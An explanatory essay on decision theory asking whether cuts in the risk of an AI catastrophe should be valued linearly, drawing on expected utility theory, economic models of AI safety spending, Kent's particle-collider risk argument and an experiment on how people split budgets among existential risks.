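# Should reductions in the risk of an AI catastrophe be valued linearly?

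## What does it mean to value a risk reduction linearly?

Valuing a risk reduction linearly means judging its worth by its size alone, regardless of the initial risk. A fall in the probability of a disaster from 50% to 40% is then worth as much as a fall from 10% to zero. This view follows from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or choosing good means to one's ends. Much reasoning about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) takes for granted that each percentage point of risk a project removes is worth the same. Decision theorists, the philosophers and economists who study rational choice, have argued for decades about whether rationality requires valuing risk reductions this way.

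### Terms

"Catastrophe" is hard to define. H. Orri Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* starts with the train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and led to two days of national mourning. Road accidents in Austria killed 552 people in 2010, but few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares three definitions. Peterson sets a threshold and counts any outcome at or below it as catastrophic. Keeney says that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with the smaller probability of a larger toll is more catastrophic. On this definition, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything leading up to it. The definitions differ on train crashes, but human extinction falls below any threshold that Peterson might sensibly set. An AI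 catastrophe, then, is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction or a loss of comparable scale, and "survival" is the absence of such an outcome.

A probability can be either a chance or a credence. A chance is an objective probability, a feature of the world rather than of anyone's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* gives the toss of a coin and the decay of a radioactive atom as examples. A credence is a person's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. Someone betting on a football match has a credence that the home side will win, but she can hardly claim to know the chance. Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the result may depend on whether a hot-headed midfielder gets a red card, and even if he has got one in 10% of his games so far, nobody knows what mood he will be in on the day. When a person does know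 the chance, and knows nothing else relevant, her credence should match it, a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle.

The probabilities of some catastrophes are much better known than others. Stefánsson notes in his survey that astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid collision with good confidence. He treats climate change as less certain, citing an estimate of at least a 10% chance of catastrophic consequences, which is only a lower bound. He considers AI more uncertain still, because experts will often name a probability of extinction from AI but would readily accept that it is a guess. The 50%, 40% and 10% in the comparison above are therefore stipulations, and it is simplest to begin by treating them as known chances. People often say "chance" for any probability, which is usually harmless. Beckstead and Thomas acknowledge doing this in *A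 paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and add that the distinction between chances and other probabilities may be especially important if chances can bear value.

Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is to some person or society. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its best-known form in the 1940s, found a way to get such numbers from a person's preferences between lotteries, where a "lottery" is any prospect whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Stefánsson and Bradley (2017) explain the method in *What Is Risk Aversion?* The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For a commuter, these might be arriving on time and missing her meeting altogether. If she is indifferent between arriving ten minutes late for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of arriving on time and a 1/4 chance of missing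 the meeting, then arriving ten minutes late has a utility of 3/4.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Say the train gives our commuter an 80% chance of being on time and a 20% chance of missing the meeting, while the car gives her a 40% chance of being on time and a 60% chance of being ten minutes late. The train's expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The car's is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. She should drive, although the train is twice as likely to get her there on time.

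### The score

Now apply the same sum to a catastrophe. Let u(S) be the utility of survival, u(C) the utility of catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. The prospect as a whole is worth

(1 − p) · u(S) + p · u(C).

Suppose some measure cuts the probability of catastrophe by d. The prospect is then worth

(1 − p + d) · u(S) + (p − d) · u(C).

Subtract the first line from the second and what remains is the value of the cut:

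d · [u(S) − u(C)].

The linear score of a risk reduction is its size multiplied by the difference in value between survival and catastrophe. It does not depend on the starting risk p.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventional, so we can set the value of survival at 100 and of catastrophe at 0. Reducing the risk from 50% to 40% then raises the expected utility from 50 to 60, and reducing it from 10% to zero raises it from 90 to 100. The gain is 10 in both cases. Stefánsson makes the same calculation with smaller steps, and finds that reducing the risk from 0.51 to 0.50 has the same expected utility as reducing it from 0.01 to 0. He adds that one might wonder whether this is true when the stake is a catastrophe.

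A linear valuation treats a cut in risk from 50% to 40% as equal to a cut from 10% to zero, unless the cuts also differ in how they affect the value of the outcomes. One might understandably prefer the second cut, because it removes all of the risk, whereas the first removes only a fifth of it and leaves people living under a very serious threat.

The general form of the claim is that a lottery with any number of outcomes and known chances is worth the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their chances. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) call this Linearity in *How Valuable are Chances?*

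### Linear in probability, or linear in deaths?

People often confuse this claim with the claim that twice as many deaths are twice as bad. The two are independent, and expected utility theory implies only the claim about probability.

Stefánsson's survey gives an example in which exactly one person dies on the roads each day, and each day there is a 1/155 chance of a train accident that kills exactly 155. Both have the same expected toll of one death a day. A planner who thinks twice as many deaths are twice as bad will worry about road and rail equally. Another planner may think that losing 155 people at once also damages a community, and count it as 310 times as bad as a single death. For her, the railway's expected badness is 310/155 = 2 a day, double that of the roads. Her valuation is still linear in probability, although it is not linear in deaths. If the chance of an accident halves,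 the railway's expected badness falls from 2 to 1, and if it halves again, to a half.

Economists explain caution about money in the same way. Most people would rather have $5 for certain than an even chance of $10 or nothing. Von Neumann–Morgenstern theory can explain this only by the second $5 being worth less to them than the first, because it weights each outcome's value by its probability. Stefánsson and Bradley retell a story of Bengt Hansson's that shows what this leaves out. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and turns down an even chance of ending up with three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him he must be averse to risk. The gambler replies that this is nonsense, because he is used to risk and simply has almost no use for a second and third copy. Another person might make the same choice because she dislikes gambling itself, and the standard theory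 would describe both of them in the same way.

The opposite combination is possible too, at least on its face. Ann and Bob are both dying of cancer, and their situations are alike in every respect that matters morally. On various moral theories, treating both is exactly twice as good as treating one. If so, Linearity requires indifference between treating one of them for certain and taking a gamble with an even chance of treating both or neither. In their paper of 2015 Stefánsson and Bradley point out that many people will reject this. Some would refuse to risk treating neither, and others would want the gamble because it is fair to give each patient some chance. Either group can still say that two patients matter twice as much as one. (A defender of the standard theory will reply that nobody can tell how much better one outcome is than another without first considering which gambles to accept,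 so the case is suggestive and no more.)

Suppose an AI catastrophe and survival are the only two possible outcomes. One person might count eight billion deaths as eight billion times as bad as one. Another might hold that extinction is thousands of times worse than that, because of all the generations who would never live. They disagree about u(C), and so about how much a ten-point cut in risk is worth. But however badness grows with the number of deaths, the calculation uses only one value for survival and one for catastrophe, so expected utility is linear in the probability of catastrophe. If u(C) is a thousand times lower, cutting the risk from 50% to 40% and cutting it from 10% to zero both become far more valuable, by the same amount. The severity of extinction is therefore neither an objection to the linear score nor an argument for it.

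An objection has to concern the probabilities themselves. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that a chance may have value of its own, beyond its usefulness in bringing about the thing it is a chance of. Someone who agrees can accept every number in the comparison and still value the cut from 10% to zero more highly, because she also cares about being free of the risk.

### When the disagreement changes what people do

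Whether risk reductions are valued linearly often makes no difference to which option is best. Suppose two safety programmes cost the same, and nothing matters except whether humanity survives. One cuts the risk from 50% to 40% and the other cuts it from 50% to 45%. The first is better either way. Bradley (2025), in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, calls this principle Choice from Chance. If two actions have the same two possible outcomes, one good and one bad, and a person knows the chances, she should choose the action that gives the good outcome the higher chance. His simplest case is a bet on whether next month's rainfall will exceed 5mm. Either side of the bet costs $5 and pays $10 if correct, so if the chance of that much rain is above one half, one should bet on it. This holds no matter how much one wants the money or exactly how the value of a bet grows with its chance of success.

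A person might value a prospect by the square of its chance of survival. (Squaring is an arbitrary choice that keeps the arithmetic easy.) On a scale from 0 to 100, she puts a 50% chance of survival at 25, a 60% chance at 36, a 90% chance at 81 and certain survival at 100. A ten-point cut in risk is therefore worth 11 to her if it starts from 50% and 19 if it starts from 10%. She still ranks the four prospects in the same order as a linear valuer, as would anyone whose valuation rises with the chance of survival. The two would always make the same choice between programmes of equal cost and known effect.

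How someone values cutting a risk from 50% to 40%, compared with cutting it from 10% to zero, affects what she would give up for each cut. Nobody chooses between the two cuts directly, because the same risk cannot start at both levels. Suppose that a ten-point cut requires delaying some useful technology, and that the delay takes 15 off the value of the prospect whatever happens. The linear valuer rejects the delay at either level of risk, because the gain of 10 is less than the loss of 15. The person who squares also rejects it when the risk is 50%, but accepts it when the risk is 10%, because she then gains 19.

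The same issue arises when a benefit comes with more risk. Stefánsson imagines a project that would raise global GDP by 0.1% but add some risk of human extinction. Expected utility theory implies that some added risk is small enough to accept. People accept small risks of death for small gains when they cross the road to pick up a dropped $10 bill, so this implication is less shocking than it sounds. But to decide how small the added risk must be, one has to know how much value a given change in risk has, not just that less risk is better.

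Sizes matter again when nobody is sure how well a programme will work. Suppose programme A is certain to cut the risk from 50% to 40%. Programme B will either cut it to 30% or leave it at 50%, and the people deciding have a credence of one half in each. The linear valuer averages survival chances of 70% and 50%, gets 60%, and is indifferent between the programmes. The person who squares survival chances averages 0.49 and 0.25, gets 0.37, and prefers B, since A gives her only 0.36. (She averages because Stefánsson and Bradley reject linear valuation only for chances and keep it for credences.) If A instead cut the risk to 39.5%, the linear valuer would prefer A, by 60.5% to 60%, and the other would still prefer B, by 0.37 to about 0.366, even though they agree on every probability and care about the same two outcomes.

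The example works only because the doubt about B concerns what the chance of survival will turn out to be. If a fair coin decided whether B succeeds, one could combine the two stages into a single 60% chance of survival, the same as the original programme A offers. Expected utility theory has an axiom to this effect, the reduction of compound lotteries, which Stefánsson illustrates in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* with a prize of £5,000. Winning the prize if a coin lands heads three times in a row is worth exactly as much as winning it if one randomly draws the only yellow ball from an urn that also holds seven white ones, because the probability is one in eight in both cases. A person who accepts that axiom can square her chances of survival when valuing them and still be indifferent between A and a coin-toss version of B.

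## What does the linear score recommend, and where does it run into trouble?

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the linear score extends the method to catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 330 million people in a country, and a programme cuts the risk of it by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected number of deaths falls by 330 million × 0.001 = 330,000. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so the cut is worth $3.3 trillion, more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year.

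The $10 million comes from estimates of how much people will pay to lower their own risk of dying by a small amount. Agencies make these estimates by asking people or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk by one in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million for a change that saves one of them on average. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, which is different from what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

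### Cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, do this calculation for the United States with much more cautious assumptions. They define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they treat nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They expect a set of measures, from vaccine research to AI safety work, to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

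With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5/9 risk of dying in such a catastrophe, so the cut in risk saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, which gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. If the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. They think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the case does not depend on future generations.

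None of these calculations uses the starting risk, so a large error in estimating it need not change their results. Shulman and Thornley estimate that risk at about 1.85% for the decade by combining the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics) with his 5% for full-scale nuclear war.

The recommendation would not hold if the estimated 0.1 percentage-point reduction in risk were much too high. To defend that estimate, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that vary in the details we are uncertain about, with each possibility as common as our evidence suggests it is likely. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This supports the 0.1 as a reasonable credence rather than a known chance.

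How many percentage points of risk a project removes also depends on what else is done. Shulman and Thornley give the example of an engineered pathogen that has a 10% probability of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% probability of causing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The overall risk is therefore 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and a system that looks for new pathogens in waste water would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter. They use the example to argue that spending far beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would add little safety.

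### Economic models of AI risk

The value of a statistical life is a price for small changes in risk, so it cannot simply be scaled up to large ones. At $10 million a life, each person would pay $1 million for a ten-percentage-point cut in their risk of death, more than most people have. Economists account for this by modelling how each dollar matters more to people as they give up more of their income.

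Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. She maximises

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV,

where δ(x) is the risk of extinction that remains after the spending, V is the value of the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Extinction counts as zero. In Jones's version of u, doubling a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth a quarter as much to her. She cares nothing for future generations.

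The solution is roughly that the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption. Jones suggests 0.01, 1% and 180 as cautious values, which give 1.8%. His full baseline assumes that spending is more effective. The risk is 1% over ten years, spending could in principle remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

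Jones acknowledges that these inputs are highly uncertain. He ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, and the optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33.1% of the runs, the optimal amount was zero because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

The optimal share of GDP also rises with the starting risk, from 8.3% at a risk of 0.5% to 15.8% at 1% and 23.2% at 2%. This is consistent with the linear score, because each percentage point of survival still adds the same amount, βV/100. The share rises because Jones assumes that a given sum removes the same fraction of the risk that money can remove, whatever the starting risk, so it removes more percentage points when the risk is higher.

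Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, turn the question round and ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept for the sake of faster growth. In their simplest case the planner can do without transformative AI, meaning AI that does all economically valuable work better than people, and have growth of 1.75% a year. Or she can let such an AI take over. It then either kills everyone at once, with probability p, or produces growth of perhaps 30% a year indefinitely. If W₀ is the value of the slow future and W₁ the value of the fast one, she is indifferent when

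W₀ = (1 − p) · W₁.

The largest risk she will accept is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁, the fraction of the fast future's value that comes from the extra growth.

The extinction risk the planner will accept now depends on θ, a number that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner discount the future at 3% a year. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit, and the planner will accept up to a 45% risk of immediate extinction. If θ is 1.5, which they consider realistic, utility approaches a ceiling and she will accept no more than 0.28%. If θ is 2, the most she will accept is about 0.001%. If θ is 0.7, the future with fast growth has infinite value and she will accept any risk short of certainty.

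All four planners value probabilities linearly and differ only in how much they value growth. Economists call θ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, but that name can mislead. The gambler with no use for a third copy of his book may refuse a bet because the extra copy is worth little to him, even if he has no aversion to risk itself. Growiec and Prettner warn that willingness to even out consumption over time need not match willingness to risk extinction, although their formula uses one number for both.

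The low figure of 0.28% also depends on the break-even level of consumption, at which living is no better than being dead. The formula sets this level at one unit, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 units. With θ at 1.5, that already puts them within half a percent of the ceiling on utility, so growth can add almost nothing. If people today consumed 100 times the break-even level instead, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 6%.

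Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the risk if nobody can stop the technology. With θ at 1, which treats extinction as less bad than their preferred value does, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is better supported than any of the exact percentages, because actual spending is close to zero as a share of GDP and Jones reaches the same conclusion with risks of 2% or less.

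### The size of the future

Jones's baseline leaves out future generations. When he adds one future population equal in size to the present one, optimal spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for reducing existential risk includes everyone who might ever live.

The best-known form of this argument, as Shulman and Thornley set it out, has three premises. The expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and other things equal a future with more good lives is better. Suppose, then, that the future might contain 10⁵² lives, a number that makes sense only if civilisation spreads far beyond the Earth. Give that figure a credence of just 1% and ignore every other possibility. The expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Now suppose someone can reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, which is a billionth of a billionth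 of one percentage point. The expected gain is

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The arithmetic is correct. The result is about 10^20 times the world's present population, for a change in risk that no one could ever detect.

A more modest forecast gives a much smaller gain. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent supposes that about 10 billion people live on Earth at any time, for a hundred years each, until the planet becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ future lives. With the same 1% credence and the same tiny reduction in risk, the gain is one hundred-thousandth of a life.

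If someone gives the larger forecast a credence of 1% and the smaller one 99%, her expected number of future lives is still about 10⁵⁰, because the smaller forecast adds a negligible amount. So the forecast she thinks is almost certainly right makes no difference to what she should do.

Shulman and Thornley object that the argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long. They would have governments give weight to future generations to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for it. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion, which they think is enough to build large refuges where some people could survive a catastrophe. Their objection concerns what governments may do with other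 people's money, not the arithmetic, so someone who accepts the three premises could still follow the arithmetic when spending her own money.

### Can expected deaths measure an acceptable risk?

Kent's own concern was a particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and they used this to calculate upper limits on the danger. One group's main limit was a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million, over the ten years of the experiment, which the group called safe.

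Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, reportedly called the multiplication "absurd". At that limit, each person's risk of death is only one in 50 million, about what a typical American faces from sharks each year.

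To justify multiplying, Kent assumes that the loss of N lives is at least N times as bad as the loss of one. He also assumes that rational people are averse to risk, so that a gamble is worth no more than the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Together these assumptions make a 2 × 10⁻⁸ risk of killing everyone at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. For Kent, then, expected deaths set a minimum for how bad a risk is, and it may be much worse.

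The minimum requires only the assumption about numbers of lives. A linear valuer who accepts that assumption will also treat the risk as at least as bad as 120 deaths. Kent's assumption about risk goes further, and if a gamble can be worth less than the average of its outcomes' values, then Linearity is false. Suppose the certainty of catastrophe has a badness of 100. On Kent's principle, a 10% risk has a badness of at least 10, so removing the last ten percentage points of risk is worth at least 10. Removing the other ninety is then worth at most 90, so on average a ten-point cut higher up is worth no more than the final one. Kent supports the principle by pointing out that people buy insurance and that investors want higher returns on riskier investments, but the declining value of extra money explains both facts just as well.

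Kent also compares the collider with other public policy. British guidelines on radioactive waste aimed to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people below one in a million a year, and an accident of that kind would typically kill fewer than ten people. He argues that, to be consistent, we should keep the risk of killing everyone well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and well below 10⁻²² if future lives count.

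One objection to a threshold is that it ignores the benefits for which people accept risks. Kent partly agrees, allowing that even a small probability that collider research will one day save a great many lives could weigh against a very small probability of disaster. But the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible, not that it was worth taking. Others argued that asteroids already pose perhaps a one-in-a-billion risk of human extinction each year, so a smaller artificial risk is nothing to worry about. Kent finds this unconvincing, because the fact that everyone will die of something would be a poor defence for an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year.

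The estimated risk from AI is much higher. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median respondent put the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 5%. That is 2.5 million times the upper bound in the collider case, though the 5% is an estimate, not a bound. In a world of 8 billion people, a 5% risk of extinction means 400 million expected deaths.

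The linear score also doesn't answer Kent's question, because it measures only the value of a change in risk. Cutting the risk from 50% to 40% scores very highly but still leaves 3.2 billion expected deaths. Whether anyone should run a risk that large depends on what they would gain by it and who gets to decide.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

The linear score favours pursuing any gain, however improbable, if the gain is large enough. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a one-in-10³⁰ chance of saving them all outweighs the certainty of saving everyone now alive. Any project with a far-fetched story about the distant future could then compete with ordinary work on AI safety, and the one with the largest claimed gain would probably win, which seems a ridiculous way to choose.

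Whether the objection applies to AI risk depends on whether the relevant probability is that of a catastrophe or the amount by which one person can change it. According to most of the estimates that Shulman and Thornley report, the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Besides the survey's 5%, they cite Ord's 10% over a century and Joseph Carlsmith's more than 10% by 2070. But the score multiplies the stakes by the change in probability, and the change one person makes may be tiny. If $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, then a donor who gives $1,000 cuts it, on average, by 2.5 × 10⁻¹² (1 in 400 billion).

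It would still be a mistake for her to ignore so small a number. If 400 million people could each give $1,000, but all of them disregarded any effect smaller than one in a billion, none of them would give, and the world would forgo a cut in risk that they could easily have funded together. She can also justify the gift without counting 10⁵² future lives. A catastrophe on Shulman and Thornley's definition kills at least 5 billion people, so the whole programme prevents at least 5 million expected deaths, at a cost of $80,000 each. That is far below what American agencies spend to save a life. The small probability is not a problem here because it is a share of a larger one, and because the stakes are only as large as the present population.

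Cases where the total probability is also tiny are harder, and no theory handles them comfortably. Beckstead and Thomas show why with a series of trades. Suppose you can save ten lives for certain. Someone offers to multiply the number of lives by ten if you accept a 0.1% relative reduction in the probability of success. That sounds like a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. After 10,000 trades, you have about one chance in 22,000 of saving 10¹⁰⁰⁰¹ lives, and otherwise you save nobody. With more trades, you can make the probability as small as you like.

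Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends every trade that accepts a minute increase in risk for a vastly greater gain, and timid if it recommends against some of these trades. A theory can avoid being either only by denying that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The planner with θ at 1.5 is timid. Her utility has a ceiling, and once consumption has passed about 470,000 units (ten times today's level, on the scale above), she would refuse to multiply it by ten if this meant a 0.1% risk of death. A ceiling on utility therefore keeps remote possibilities from dominating her decisions, even though she still values probabilities linearly. But beyond some point, further improvements to the future hardly matter to her. People who think that a future with a thousand times as many happy lives is a thousand times better cannot accept such a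 ceiling, and Bostrom's argument appeals most to them.

### When the expected value does not exist

The linear score cannot rank two risks of extinction if the future is infinitely valuable. This happens in Growiec and Prettner's model when θ is 0.7 and the discount rate is only 0.2% a year. Utility then grows faster than the discount rate shrinks it, so the value of the future is infinite with or without transformative AI. A 1% risk of extinction leaves an expected value of 0.99 × ∞ and a 99% risk leaves 0.01 × ∞, both of which are infinite. Growiec and Prettner mark these cases as "not defined". At a discount rate of 1%, only the future with transformative AI is infinitely valuable, so under the linear score the planner should build it even if it is 99.99% certain to kill everyone.

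Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher who works on decision theory, has argued that the expected value of the future may be undefined for a reason other than the very low discount rates, even if every possible future has a finite value. This happens if extremely good and extremely bad futures are both possible and their probabilities do not fall fast enough as their values become more extreme.

A simple game shows how this can happen. Toss a coin until it first lands heads, on toss number n. If n is odd you win 2ⁿ/n units of value, and if n is even you lose that amount. The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

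1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

The sum approaches 0.69 when the terms are added in this order. But if you take two gains for every loss (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on), the sum of the same terms approaches 1.04. Reordering the terms can produce any total. Possible futures, unlike coin tosses, have no natural order, so there may be no fact about which total is right.

If the future after survival is like this game, then u(S) is undefined, and so is d · [u(S) − u(C)]. The linear score therefore gives no reason to prefer a ten-point cut in risk to a ten-point increase.

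Few people would conclude that it doesn't matter whether humanity survives. Those who count only the present generation, as Shulman and Thornley do in their main argument, avoid the problem because their sums are finite. Putting a ceiling and a floor on utility also avoids it. Wilkinson suggests strengthening expected value theory with further principles so that it can rank such prospects. Christian Tarsney explores a weaker rule, stochastic dominance, under which one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some. Anyone who wants to value the whole future linearly therefore has to add something to expected value theory.

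### Survival is not one outcome

The score also assigns a single value to survival, but William MacAskill and a co-author have argued that futures without a catastrophe differ greatly in value. If so, a policy's effect on the risk of catastrophe is only part of what we want to know about it.

Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about estimates of doom, meaning human extinction or permanent disempowerment. They calculate the total probability of doom from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over if it arrives, that its goals conflict with human flourishing if it takes over, and that nobody can correct its goals later even if they were good at first. Different combinations can produce similar totals. The table shows calculations of the other outcomes for three of their illustrations.

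| Probabilities of arrival, takeover, bad goals and uncorrectable goals | No transformative AI | AI arrives but does not take over | AI takes over and serves people well | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

The risk of doom hardly varies across the three rows, but they differ in what survival would look like. In the first row, the world will most likely carry on much as it is, while in the third, a benevolent machine will most likely govern it. Growiec and Prettner rank the machine-governed future highest because growth explodes only there. Someone who values self-government more than growth might rank it below a future in which people stay in charge.

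A policy can reduce the risk of catastrophe and still make things worse. Suppose that a flourishing future is worth 100, a bleak but survivable one 20, and a catastrophe 0. The current probabilities are 25%, 25% and 50%, so the expected value is 25 + 5 = 30. Strict surveillance would cut the risk of catastrophe to 40%, but it would also lower the probability of flourishing to 20% and raise that of the bleak future to 40%. The expected value would fall to 20 + 8 = 28. Another policy might leave the risk of catastrophe at 50% but raise the probability of flourishing to 35%, with 15% for the bleak future. Its expected value would be 35 + 3 = 38, although it would score zero for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

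Expected utility theory can handle all of this, provided that each kind of future, including those in which the survivors face further dangers, has its own value and a probability under every policy. The formula d · [u(S) − u(C)] is safe to use when a programme changes the probability of catastrophe but not the relative probabilities of the futures in which people survive. A programme to make laboratories safer may come close to meeting this condition, but a treaty that gives one government control of all advanced AI almost certainly would not.

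## Why can equal reductions differ in worth even on the linear view?

Under the linear score, two ten-point cuts in risk have equal value only if both lower the total probability of catastrophe by ten points and both lead to the same future. When either condition fails, someone can value the cuts differently and still value her chance of survival linearly. She may also pay different sums for two cuts that she values equally, because money is worth less to people who are likely to die. So people who treat equal reductions unequally may still accept linear valuation.

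### Several risks at once

Suppose humanity faces two independent risks this century, a 50% risk of extinction from AI and a 10% risk of extinction from an engineered pandemic. Humanity has to survive both, so its probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Cutting the AI risk to 40% raises this to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. Eliminating the pandemic risk instead raises it to 0.5 × 1 = 50%. Each measure takes ten percentage points off one risk, but cutting the AI risk adds nine points to overall survival, while eliminating the pandemic risk adds only five. On the linear view, the cut in AI risk is therefore worth nearly twice as much.

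Preventing a pandemic does no lasting good if AI kills everyone anyway. In general, a cut of d in one risk raises the overall probability of survival by d times the probability of surviving all the others. The starting level of the risk being cut makes no difference. With the pandemic risk fixed at 10%, a ten-percentage-point cut in AI risk raises the overall probability of survival by nine points, whether the AI risk starts at 50% or at 10%.

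Measures against separate risks also make each other more valuable. Once the pandemic risk is gone, the same cut in AI risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of nine. Shulman and Thornley's two safeguards against an engineered pathogen make each other less valuable, because either one could stop the same disaster.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget among several independent risks. Let s be the probability of surviving a given risk if nobody spends anything on it. Let a, which they call the risk's addressability, be the amount that spending the whole budget on it would add to that probability. If a fraction v of the budget goes to this risk, the probability of surviving it is s + a · v. The aim is to maximise the product of these probabilities across all the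 risks.

The best division of the budget depends on the ratio s/a for each risk, where s is the probability of surviving it before any spending and a is how much the full budget would add to that probability. An extra dollar raises overall survival by the largest proportion when it goes to the risk with the lowest s/a + v, where v is the share of the budget that risk has already received. Spending should therefore start with the lowest ratio and continue there until another risk has an equal value of s/a + v. Suppose there are two risks, with survival probabilities of 30% and 45%, and the full budget would add 30 percentage points to either. The ratios are 1 and 1.5, so the first half of the budget should all go to the more dangerous risk. The two values are then equal, and the risks should share the rest equally. The final split is 75% to 25%, which gives an overall survival probability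 of 27.6%, compared with 27% for an even split.

A low chance of survival can therefore be a reason to spend more on a risk, even if the spending reduces that risk by fewer percentage points. Elga and colleagues give the example of one catastrophe that humanity has a 4% probability of surviving and another that it has a 40% probability of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the probability of surviving both becomes 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). The five-point gain more than doubles that probability, whereas the forty-point gain exactly doubles it.

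To see whether people recognise this, Elga and colleagues asked participants to imagine running an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. They had to divide $100 million among three independent risks so as to minimise the probability that any of the disasters would happen. They were told each disaster's probability and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 such problems and gave each participant six. In the first experiment, 783 Americans finished the task and passed an attention check.

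Participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The best allocations averaged 0.83, and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. However, the researchers seem to have used the average allocation for each problem. Averaging across people who favour different risks makes the split look more even than their individual choices were, so the true bias may be smaller.

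Participants also paid too little attention to how likely humanity was to survive each risk to begin with, though they did tend to give more to risks that money could reduce further. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule that weighs low baseline survival and addressability (how far money could reduce the risk) separately. The rule matched the best allocations with weights of 3.63 on low baseline survival and 2.98 on addressability, and matched the participants' allocations with weights of 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore gave baseline survival only about a quarter of the weight it had in the best allocations.

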